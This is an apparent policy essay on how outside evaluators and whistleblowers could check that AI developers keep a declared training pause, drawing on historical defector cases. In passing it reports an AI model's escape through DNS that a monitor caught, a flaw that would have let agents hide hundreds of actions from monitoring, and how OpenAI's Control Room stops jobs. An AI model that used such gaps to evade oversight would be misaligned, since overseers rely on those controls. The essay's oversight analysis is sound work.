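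Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, goes further than any other known arrangement of this kind. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch). The company compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors in large banks.

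Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic staff may share almost everything except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The ban on sharing architecture would hardly matter for checking a pause, since a witness can name a training run without describing the model's design. The ban on sharing privileged information could matter more. If Anthropic's lawyers had advised managers on whether a run was allowed, that advice might be the best evidence that the managers knew the run was prohibited.

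Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question these without revealing what they cover. Redactions have already removed a good deal from METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. A report on a pause would be less vulnerable to redaction, because its main finding could be a single sentence about whether a training run took place.

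The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff. It isn't clear whether Anthropic agreed. Encouraging employees to talk is useful, but each must decide whether to do so, and one who regularly visits METR's office may attract attention. Scheduled private interviews would avoid that.

### What assessors can ask at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. ITPro reported that the company promised assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including discussions with staff. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

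Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they can talk to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce can likewise speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved. This is close to the opposite of interviewing everyone, because the company knows which few employees might have said something and can leave out anyone who knows too much.

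OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and these terms fall well short of that. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, believes the company is quietly retreating from the promise. OpenAI is right that embedded assessment has no common standards yet, and it also has secrets to protect. It says it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Talking to more staff could also speed up the assessors' other work. During the Hugging Face investigation, outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An engineer might have saved them a lot of reading by telling them which logs mattered.

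### When Apollo can publish what an employee said

According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a forbidden training run began on 3 December. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement. If OpenAI were hiding the run, it would be unlikely to agree, and it would learn from the request that somebody had talked. If only a few employees were approved, it might soon guess which one had talked.

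Apollo could instead try to prove the claim from other evidence. But its access covers things like selected models, training data and monitoring records, and presumably would not include the records of a covert run. If Apollo could not prove the claim, it could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation. Readers would then know that something was unconfirmed, but perhaps not that it concerned a training run.

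One good reason for the rule is that employees can be mistaken, and an assessor who published their every remark would soon spread false stories and trade secrets. Another is that a formal attestation makes the company answerable for a fact that it could otherwise dismiss as one engineer's opinion. The rule probably works well enough for ordinary safety questions, such as how often a monitor runs, since OpenAI has little reason to deny a harmless fact.

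Requiring the company to confirm an employee's claim, unless Apollo can prove it some other way, works badly when the employee is accusing the company. A better rule for a pause would let the assessor publish that a credible employee had reported a possible breach and that the assessor could not yet confirm it, without naming the employee or the model. The company could add its reply. Mistaken reports would harm some honest developers under this rule, so the assessor would need to judge carefully which reports were credible.

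### Does any agreement cover a pause?

None of OpenAI's four agreements appears to use staff testimony. Apollo is studying whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it will see whichever runs OpenAI shows it. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and a declared pause is one of those commitments.

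METR's work at OpenAI comes closest. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run to date, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the checkpoints are reliably dated, METR might be able to compare when the run was active with OpenAI's public account. But this would cover only a run that OpenAI had chosen to disclose, not a covert one.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is also about safety, and METR's website lists no check of a pause among its publications up to 5 November. The agreement's terms could more easily cover such a check, though, because METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices without the company's permission. If METR's staff are inside Anthropic when the delay to pretraining ends in January, they could interview everyone able to start a large job and publish the date the run began. Anthropic would only have to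 agree that the start date is not a secret.

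## How can an insider's claim be confirmed or refuted?

An outsider can confirm an insider's claim by finding evidence that doesn't depend on the insider, such as power records or an account from someone on another team. Refuting a false claim is usually harder, because an honest developer may have to account for everything its chips were doing at the time. Nobody appears to have tested an insider's claim about a training pause yet, so the best examples come from people who described secret weapons programmes.

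### Vanunu's photographs

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985, according to the indictment quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction*. He smuggled in a camera and took more than 60 photographs of the plant that made plutonium and weapon parts. In 1986, he told his story to Britain's Sunday Times.

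The reporter Peter Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that a mistake in reporting Vanunu's claim would have had severe consequences for him, his newspaper and its editor. Journalists questioned Vanunu for four weeks, according to Hounam's *Revealed*, and asked the nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby to interview him and look for scientific flaws. Barnaby found that the flow rates Vanunu quoted for the plant fitted the amount of plutonium it was supposed to make. Someone inventing the story would have needed enough expertise to make those figures agree.

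Theodore Taylor, who had worked on America's first bomb designs, studied the photographs and a transcript of Vanunu's evidence. According to The Sunday Times' *October 5, 1986* (1986), scientists the paper consulted then calculated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, ten times the previous estimate. That number was less certain than the description of the plant, because Vanunu had seen the plant himself but the scientists had calculated the number.

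Prosecutors tried to prove that Vanunu had sold secrets for profit after losing his job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Sirens Drown Out a Handcuffed Vanunu*, while his lawyer said he wanted to start a nuclear debate in Israel. The photographs showed the same equipment whatever his motive. They also remained available after Israeli agents took him out of Britain, shortly before the article appeared, and nobody outside Israel could question him.

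### What Powell left out of Hussein Kamel's account

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq handed over a large cache of hidden documents before United Nations inspectors had interviewed him, and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Kamel for hiding the documents. A developer that learned an engineer was about to talk might likewise disclose a covert training run first and blame the engineer's team.

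Kamel then told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, though it had kept designs. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had admitted making the nerve agent VX only because Kamel defected. He didn't mention that Kamel had also said Iraq had destroyed the weapons.

After the American invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of biological weapons and no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones, according to the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine the intelligence failure. Kamel could speak only about Iraq up to 1995, so his statement couldn't have settled what Iraq had in 2003. But leaving out half of his statement made his evidence look much worse for Iraq than it was.

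A rival could quote an AI engineer selectively. If the engineer said that a forbidden run had started but that managers had stopped it after two days, the rival might repeat only that it had started. Whoever receives the engineer's report should therefore write down the whole statement and ask the engineer to check it.

### Curveball and the problem of false support

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make biological weapons. German intelligence controlled access to him. It passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The CIA never had access to him. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington,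 says that Colin Powell's claims to the UN Security Council about biological weapons still rested mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from him.

He turned out to be a fabricator. The DIA did not even try to validate his reports, which the commission called a major failure in a passage reproduced by OnTheIssues. Analysts had noticed signs of unstable behaviour but discounted them. A hundred reports may also have seemed more convincing than one, although they all came from the same man.

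Some of the apparent support for Curveball's story was worthless. An Iraqi exile group introduced American officials to another informant, who also described mobile laboratories. Intelligence officers soon judged him a fabricator too, but analysts continued to use his report. An official message from December 2002 suggested that American contractors had confirmed or copied Curveball's design and found that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built a mock-up or produced any biological agent. There were apparently only drawings, which could not confirm Curveball's story because they would have repeated any lie in his description.

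### Five questions about an engineer's claim

Suppose a developer has paused pretraining, and one of its engineers tells METR that the company ran a large training job from 2 to 22 December. The engineer names the cluster and says the job used 10,000 H100 chips.

METR would first need to know how the engineer learned this. Someone who had watched the model's errors fall on a screen would be a much better witness than a technician who had replaced broken parts. METR should ask this about each part of the story, because the engineer might have seen the job but only heard about its purpose.

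It should then look for details that could prove the story wrong. If the engineer remembers that the job crashed early on 9 December, the cluster's fault records should show it. The number of chips also allows a rough estimate of the computation used. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training jobs typically achieve about 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would do about 7 × 10^24 operations in three weeks, seven times the limit for experiments in the model attestation.

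A second witness would help only if they had learned about the job in a different way from the first. Two engineers who had read the same chat message would count as one source, and so would three newspapers quoting the same engineer.

The account should also stay broadly the same over time. METR could repeat the interview a week later and ask about events in a different order. Small mistakes are normal, and a story that never varies may be rehearsed. It would be more worrying if the engineer kept changing the dates to fit what the developer had just disclosed.

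An insider's motive should count least, because an engineer who is angry about a missed promotion might still be telling the truth, and a sincere one might be mistaken. Motive matters more when there is little else to check, as with Jacob Coxon's general warning about the industry. METR should still ask whether the engineer owns shares in a rival company or has talked to one, since either would be a reason to demand stronger corroboration.

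### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | What would support the claim | How the developer could innocently explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job records | The developer's computing team | A job of the right size on those dates | It was a permitted evaluation or security test |
| Chip allocation | The chip scheduler and the teams that lost chips | A large booking that took chips from other projects | The chips were reserved for a project that started late |
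| Power use | The data centre's owner and its electricity supplier | Three weeks at nearly full power | The cluster was serving customers |
| Saved model files | The developer or its cloud company | A series of files in which the model's weights gradually change | Staff copied files from an older run, which gave them new dates |
| A second witness | An employee on another team | Evaluators say they weren't using the cluster booked in their name | The booking was out of date and another permitted team was using it |

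According to Fortune, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during its August pause, so an engineer who saw only a busy cluster could easily have mistaken permitted work for a breach.

METR can also check an innocent explanation. If the developer says the cluster was running an evaluation, there should be a team that requested it, a list of tests and some results. Three weeks of computing with no results would make the explanation much less believable.

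Checkpoints (saved versions of the model's weights) would be the best evidence of training, because evaluating a model or serving it to customers leaves the weights unchanged. An investigator could start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. A match would show that the checkpoints came from a training run, but the investigator would need other records to establish when the run took place.

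Power records are weaker evidence of training, but someone outside the developer may hold them. Including its share of server and cooling power, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them would draw about 14 megawatts and use around 7 gigawatt-hours over three weeks. An electricity bill could disprove an insider's claim of training by showing that the cluster had been idle, but high use could not prove the claim, because answering customers' questions also uses power.

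More detailed readings might distinguish the two. In a large training job, thousands of chips tend to compute and then exchange results at the same time, so their combined power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Lockwood's notes on OpenAI's infrastructure describe a 2026 paper, written with the company, that includes power readings from a typical training loop. A developer could probably disguise the pattern if it knew someone was watching.

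### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's Control Room, a system announced in November 2026, might hold some of the job records an investigator would want. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it tracks research jobs and can stop them. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique identifier. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, it loses access to model output within 35 seconds. Jobs involving agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do.

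OpenAI says it continuously looks for software that runs models without going through Control Room. It uses automated checks and AI agents for this, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. But it has not published an independent assessment showing that it has closed every way around the system.

These records could be quite useful for checking a pause on reinforcement learning. An RL run constantly needs output from the model it is training, so anyone running one covertly would have to register it, perhaps under a false description, or avoid the system altogether. An investigator could look for jobs with suspicious descriptions or for unauthorised software.

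A pretraining run might never need Control Room's permission, because the model learns from existing text and needs to generate little or none of its own. Even when Control Room stops a job, the underlying process can continue without model output. Clean Control Room records would therefore do little to confirm or refute the engineer's claim unless OpenAI also required pretraining jobs to register.

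OpenAI's monitoring can produce precise records. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that OpenAI credits a monitor with finding September's escape through the DNS system. According to CIOL, the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model's request, a person acknowledged it three minutes later, and the run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. Similar records for a disputed job could settle within a day when it started and stopped.

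Outsiders appear to have no general right to inspect Control Room's records. The nearest precedent is the pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which took place before OpenAI announced the system. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organization could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redacted material.

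That pilot shows that OpenAI can let outsiders examine sensitive systems without giving them copies to take away. The reviewers also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, which is a reason not to trust logs too much. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards.

The developer could make its job records more trustworthy with a fairly simple change. Each night, it could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of that day's records, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the records. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the jobs, and an investigator could later check that the records still matched it. The developer could still enter a false description on the day, but it couldn't change the description after hearing an accusation without being detected.

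### Why it is harder to show that nothing happened

If the engineer were wrong, the developer could truthfully say that it had no record of the run. This denial would be weak evidence against the claim, because a developer that had hidden the run would say the same.

A specific claim is easier to refute. If an engineer alleged a secret training run on a named cluster from 2 to 22 December, the developer could show what that cluster was doing on those dates and let an investigator repeat part of that work. If the engineer said only that there was a secret run "somewhere, this winter", the developer would have to account for the use of all its chips over months.

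*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a way to check an insider's claim, called compute accounting. Inspectors would check that a developer's declared jobs were real, then check whether those jobs added up to all the work its chips could have done. They would estimate that total with instruments such as power meters. Engineers still have to solve several technical problems before the method would work reliably.

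Even a small gap in the accounts could hide a training run. A developer with 200,000 H100s that could explain 95 per cent of their use would have done well, but the other 5 per cent would equal 10,000 chips, the number in the engineer's claim. Some chips are always idle, broken or running jobs that nobody labelled properly. The records are also enormous. According to Lockwood's notes, OpenAI processes more than nine petabytes of logs a day, or about 190 petabytes over three weeks. A company would normally delete much of this after a while, but doing so after an accusation would look suspicious.

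A developer could also be training on chips at another site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an early system of nuclear inspections concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. An honest AI developer could open every cluster it owned to inspection and still be suspected of renting another. Statements from the main cloud companies would reduce that suspicion but not remove it.

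An investigator should be able to conclude that the evidence confirms the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it unresolved. Calling an unresolved claim false would discourage future witnesses, and treating it as proven would be unfair to the developer.

### How false reports could exhaust an investigator

Most false reports would probably be honest mistakes. An engineer might mistake a security test for training, or might not know that managers had changed the terms of the pause. Other false reports might come from pranksters or people with a grudge.

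A rival might also plant a false claim to damage the developer's reputation, distract its engineers or learn something from the inspection. If the rival had stolen part of the chip schedule, it could cite a real cluster and real dates in a false story about what the cluster was doing. The claim would pass a simple check of those details, so an investigator would also need evidence of the job's purpose. AI makes screenshots and logs easy to forge, which is another reason to get records directly from whoever holds them.

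Ruling out a rival's involvement would not make the engineer's claim true, though, because someone can make a false claim without being directed to. Many people suspected the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, of directing Curveball, but the CIA found no evidence that the group or any other organisation had done so, according to The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*.

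Even a few people could overwhelm a small team of investigators with reports. Two people sent nearly half of all the tips that the SEC received in 2025. If a full inspection took three investigators two weeks, a team of six could do six inspections during a six-week pause. If the team received 60 reports, only one of which was true, and chose six at random to inspect, it would have a 10 per cent chance of picking the true one.

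A quick first check of all 60 reports would help a great deal and, at half a day each, would take the team one working week. The European human rights body that encouraged Portnoy dismissed about 95 per cent of its applications at an early stage, and the same rate here would leave three reports. The team would have time to inspect all three, though it might already have dismissed the true report by mistake.

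In the quick check, the team should judge a report by how specific and checkable it is, not by whether the sender gives a name. An anonymous engineer who identifies a cluster, two dates and the time of a crash gives the team more to check than a named engineer who reports only a feeling that something is wrong.

### From a private question to an inspection

A report that isn't strong enough to justify a public accusation may still justify a question. The investigator could respond in steps, each requiring more evidence than the last:

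1. **Check the account.** Interview the witness, write down the full statement and compare it with anything available from outside the developer, such as power records from the data centre's owner. This should take a day or two.
2. **Ask privately.** Ask the developer to explain every large job in November and December, not just the one in the report. The longer period makes it harder to guess who talked. The developer should have about two days to answer.
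3. **Read the records.** If the answer is missing, vague or inconsistent with the outside evidence, examine the job and storage records directly. Interview the team listed as the user, and at least one other team.
4. **Inspect.** If the records still don't explain the job, go to the cluster, examine the saved model files and repeat part of the work that the developer says it was doing.
5. **Publish a finding.** Say whether the evidence confirms the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unresolved, and include the developer's reply.

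Asking the developer privately should resolve most honest mistakes with little harm to anyone. But it also warns a dishonest developer, which could then delete files or prepare its staff. The developer should therefore agree, before the pause starts, to keep all job records and saved models until some time after it ends. A missing file would then breach that agreement, whatever the file had contained.

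The developer should also agree to inspections in advance. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors look into suspect sites much more often under agreements that make such inspections politically easier. If every inspection has to be negotiated separately, a six-week pause could end before the investigator gets access. A few random inspections would also help, because managers could no longer infer from an inspector's arrival that somebody had talked.

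The investigator must be free to publish an unresolved finding that rests on an employee's word, even if the developer does not confirm it. Apollo did not have this freedom at OpenAI.

Other developers would still have to decide how to respond to an unresolved claim. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's group described decisions about treaty compliance as fundamentally policy judgments, and further checking would not entirely change that for a training pause. A rival might reasonably ask for another inspection based on one good witness, but before abandoning its own pause it should want the job records, the saved files or a second witness who had learned about the run independently.

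## Can the method work in China and other authoritarian states?

Staff reports could help an authoritarian government catch a company that breaks a pause the government wants. They are much less likely to expose a secret training run that the government itself ordered, at least while the pause lasts. The Soviet Union hid a far larger project for about 15 years. Most of what outsiders now know about it came from a few defectors and from others who spoke after the Soviet state collapsed.

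### A secret shared by 65,000 people

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons. At about the same time, its leaders decided to expand their germ weapons programme. They created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that it had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 at Ministry of Defence sites. Other estimates of Biopreparat's staff are closer to 30,000 to 40,000. Civilian projects never made up much more than 15 per cent of any site's work.

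Most of these people didn't know what their work was for. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how the government gave each secret activity a "legend", or cover story. If an outsider heard about work on a dangerous virus, the legend might be that scientists were developing a vaccine. Biopreparat also used the country's real programme to defend against germ weapons as cover, so a local official who asked about a nearby institute would be told that its work was defensive and therefore secret. In the same way, a developer could disguise a forbidden training run by recording it as safety research.

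Those who did know had a reason to think the work was justified. Former weapons scientists said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had made them attend briefings claiming that the United States was secretly doing the same (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. The claim was false, since President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. But FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that American disinformation in the late 1960s had implied that the United States had a clandestine programme, which may have reinforced Soviet suspicions.

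The secret nearly came out in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. A Russian-language magazine reported an explosion at the site that November. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the accident 13 years after it happened, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Western governments were also paying little attention. Davis recalls that they had closed intelligence desks after the convention, and that even after the anthrax release a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous".

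### What the defectors could and couldn't confirm

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France in 1989. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. He revealed that the programme was about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. The public didn't learn his name until 1994.

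Even with a witness that senior, confirmation took years. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites, in secret, in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's most senior managers, defected in 1992. That year Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the convention. Yet Davis says that as late as 1993, Britain and the United States were sure enough that work was continuing to challenge Russia about it.

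Neither defector could establish what had happened at the military sites, because the government had kept even Biopreparat's managers from knowing much about them. Foreign experts had still not visited those sites when Davis wrote in 1999. Zilinskas adds that under President Vladimir Putin, senior officials have gone back to claiming that the whole programme was defensive.

The case allows a very rough estimate of the leak rate in a state that severely punishes disclosure. Suppose that 5,000 of the 65,000 understood the programme's purpose. Between 1974 and 1989 that would amount to 75,000 person-years, with one decisive disclosure at the end, or a rate of about 0.0013 per cent per person per year. If only 500 understood, the rate would be 0.013 per cent. Both figures fall between the lowest and highest rates that Grimes fitted to American secrets. They could be far off, because they rest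 on a guess about who knew and on a single secret that did come out. But at either rate, 100 people who knew of a covert run would have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposing it within six months.

A covert run would also involve far fewer people, about 240 in the middle estimate for pretraining.

### Vil Mirzayanov's arrest

Vil Mirzayanov worked at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, where his job had come to include protecting its secrets from foreign spies. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the newspaper Moscow News that Russia had developed a powerful new nerve agent while it was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov the next month, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. They dropped the case in March 1994, after protests from scientists abroad, and he later moved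 to the United States.

He had described the group of poisons now called Novichok. Most people first heard the name in 2018, when the British government said someone had used one of them against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The Chemical Weapons Convention's members added the group to their list of controlled chemicals in 2019, 27 years after the article.

Mirzayanov spoke when Russia was freer than it had been for decades, and he still went to jail. Zilinskas notes that Russians can go to prison for revealing details of classified programmes from before 1992, so most won't discuss them with foreigners. Scientists in other former Soviet republics talk more openly but know less.

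### What Chinese law rewards and punishes

China is much more open to trade, travel and foreign research than the Soviet Union was, and its leading AI developers are companies rather than secret military institutes. But an engineer there who told a foreign inspector about a covert training run could be committing a serious crime.

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence. People with access to state secrets through their work need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions can continue for a period after they leave the job. The 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law also covers documents and data that relate to "national security and interests", even if they are unclassified. Under the criminal code, passing state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, or up to life in the most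 serious cases. Since 2022, the authorities have also offered rewards of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more for the most valuable reports of threats to national security, so a colleague could earn money by reporting a whistleblower.

The same government encourages employees to report their companies. In September 2019, the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to set up systems for whistleblowers and internal reports, with large rewards and strict protection for people who revealed serious violations. Rules issued for market regulators in 2021 allow rewards of up to one million yuan (about $140,000) per case. These rules were written for matters such as unsafe food and medicines, so the government would probably have to extend them to cover a training pause.

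Official encouragement doesn't always protect people who raise concerns. In December 2019, three months after the State Council's guidance, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat group about patients with an illness resembling SARS. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. He died of Covid-19 in February 2020, and a month later national investigators found that the reprimand had been improper. The guidance encourages people to inform the state but gives them no right to inform one another or the public.

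Some Chinese developers also have internal reporting channels because of their stock-market listings. American rules require the audit committee at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, to accept anonymous staff complaints about accounting. Hong Kong's exchange expects companies listed there, such as Alibaba and Zhipu, to have a whistleblowing policy or explain why they don't. Private companies have no such duty, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were private at the start of 2026. These channels deliver reports to the company itself and deal mainly with fraud and misconduct.

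Travel is harder for some AI staff than for other Chinese professionals. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterward. The Information reported the following month that some DeepSeek employees were required to hand in their passports.

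### Does the state oppose the breach or want it?

Suppose the Chinese government has ordered a pause as part of a deal with the United States, and a developer secretly starts a pretraining run. An engineer who reported the run to a regulator would be helping the government enforce its own order. The regulator could seize the company's records the same day, whereas METR has to negotiate for access. In this case, a report made in China might stop a covert run faster than one made in California.

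| Who wants the covert run | What might happen to a domestic report | What foreigners would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company | Regulators investigate and may reward the employee | Whatever Beijing decides to tell them |
| The company and local officials who have invested in it | Local officials may bury the report unless it reaches Beijing | Probably nothing unless Beijing intervenes |
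| The national government | The report reaches the people who ordered the run | Nothing, unless the employee contacts someone abroad |

An engineer may not be able to tell whether a secret training run at a large company was the managers' idea or a ministry's request. If reporting a run the managers started earns a reward but reporting one the ministry requested leads to prison, a cautious engineer will report neither. Domestic reporting could therefore fail even when the government sincerely wants it to work.

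As a partial remedy, Scher suggests that national leaders publicly declare that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it, and encourage staff to report it. In 1973, the head of the CIA, James Schlesinger, similarly ordered all employees to tell him about activities outside the agency's legal powers. A Chinese engineer could cite such a declaration when reporting a training run to a regulator. The declaration would also be somewhat risky for a government planning to cheat, because its own staff might take it seriously.

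Foreigners would still depend on Beijing to pass on the reports it received. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with this by requiring each country to connect its domestic reporting channels to those of an international body.

### Reaching an inspector under surveillance

If the state has ordered the covert run, an engineer needs to contact someone abroad to report it without the state noticing. The internet is a poor way to do so because governments control the gateways. WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* points out that visits to websites from China leave records on servers the government owns or controls. Encryption hides a message while it travels, but it does not help if someone has tampered with the engineer's computer or put a camera behind the desk.

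*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends meeting in person. Inspectors would secure a building near the developer's offices, and the agreement would require the developer to send its relevant staff there regularly, for visits of equal length. Published papers would help inspectors decide whom to expect. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the paper for DeepSeek-V3, 177 contributors to Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 authors for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Two interviewers could see all 544 people for 20 minutes each in a little over two weeks. Inspectors could also use a person's publications to check for impostors.

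The plan has two weaknesses. A government could staff a covert run with people who had never signed an attestation. It could also question everyone after each visit, and engineers might fear that interviews in China were bugged. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, which would address the bugging. But an engineer's parents or children would probably still be in China, within the government's reach. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview. In an authoritarian state this would make matters worse, because the overseer might work for the government that had ordered the run.

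To protect whistleblowers from reprisals, the draft treaty would give asylum or similar protection to people who report violations and to their families, along with documents for safe travel. The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and Thiergart rate such whistleblower programmes as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. That seems right for the country offering asylum, which can change its own law, but optimistic for the engineer, who still faces the problem Portnoy raised of how to leave if the government won't cooperate.

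Asylum would be most useful to people who are already abroad, as Pasechnik was. An AI researcher might speak at a foreign conference, or take a job in Singapore or California a few months after working on a covert run. The information would often come too late to stop a six-week run, though it could still expose a longer one. But if inspectors were known to seek out Chinese researchers at conferences, Beijing would have a reason to let fewer of them go, and to interrogate the innocent ones when they came home.

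### Is this just recruiting spies?

A Chinese official could fairly object that a foreign organisation offering secret meetings, asylum and money to Chinese engineers is behaving like an intelligence agency. Scher and colleagues mention payments as a possible addition to their treaty, but warn that these might look like paying citizens to defect.

The best reply is that China would have agreed to the reporting programme. As Rotblat argued about nuclear weapons, a citizen who reports through a legally approved channel is obeying the law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise predicts that governments would regard an agreed programme as legitimate, unlike espionage. Arms control treaties set a precedent by turning one kind of spying into an accepted form of inspection. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with the satellites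 and other equipment that each used to check on the other.

Interviewing employees is more sensitive than satellite monitoring, however, because employees can reveal a model's design in conversation or come to resent their government, and their families can be arrested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking narrow questions and letting the developer learn from its own staff what inspectors had asked, so that it could object if they were seeking secrets.

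A treaty could make retaliation a breach, as the draft does, but the accused government might say it had arrested the engineer for something else. Under the draft, inspecting a suspected site would also need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, and the first two members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own covert training run, even if the witness were convincing. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, though Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

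### Whose breach would come out first?

Suppose the United States and China each run a covert programme that 100 people know about. If each person's chance of leaking is 1 per cent a year in the United States and 0.01 per cent in China, the chance of a leak within two years is 86 per cent for the American programme and 2 per cent for the Chinese one. Two years without a leak would lower a Chinese observer's estimate of the probability that the United States has a covert programme from 20 per cent to 3 per cent, while an American observer's estimate for China would stay at about 20 per cent. The leak rates are guesses, but any large difference between them would produce the same pattern.

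This gives an American government a good reason to refuse a treaty that relied mainly on evidence from staff. It would want evidence that did not depend on anyone's courage, such as monitoring of chips and power, and it would presumably keep spying. Scher ranks whistleblowers ahead of intelligence gathering, but in China verification would probably have to rely more on intelligence.

The open country's rival may also trust its openness less than these figures imply. In August 1972, a Soviet delegation visited former American germ-weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Journalists had already watched the Army destroy its stocks. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit had been superficial, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officials came to believe that the work had simply moved to universities and companies. A Chinese official today could be just as suspicious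 if nobody in California reported a violation.

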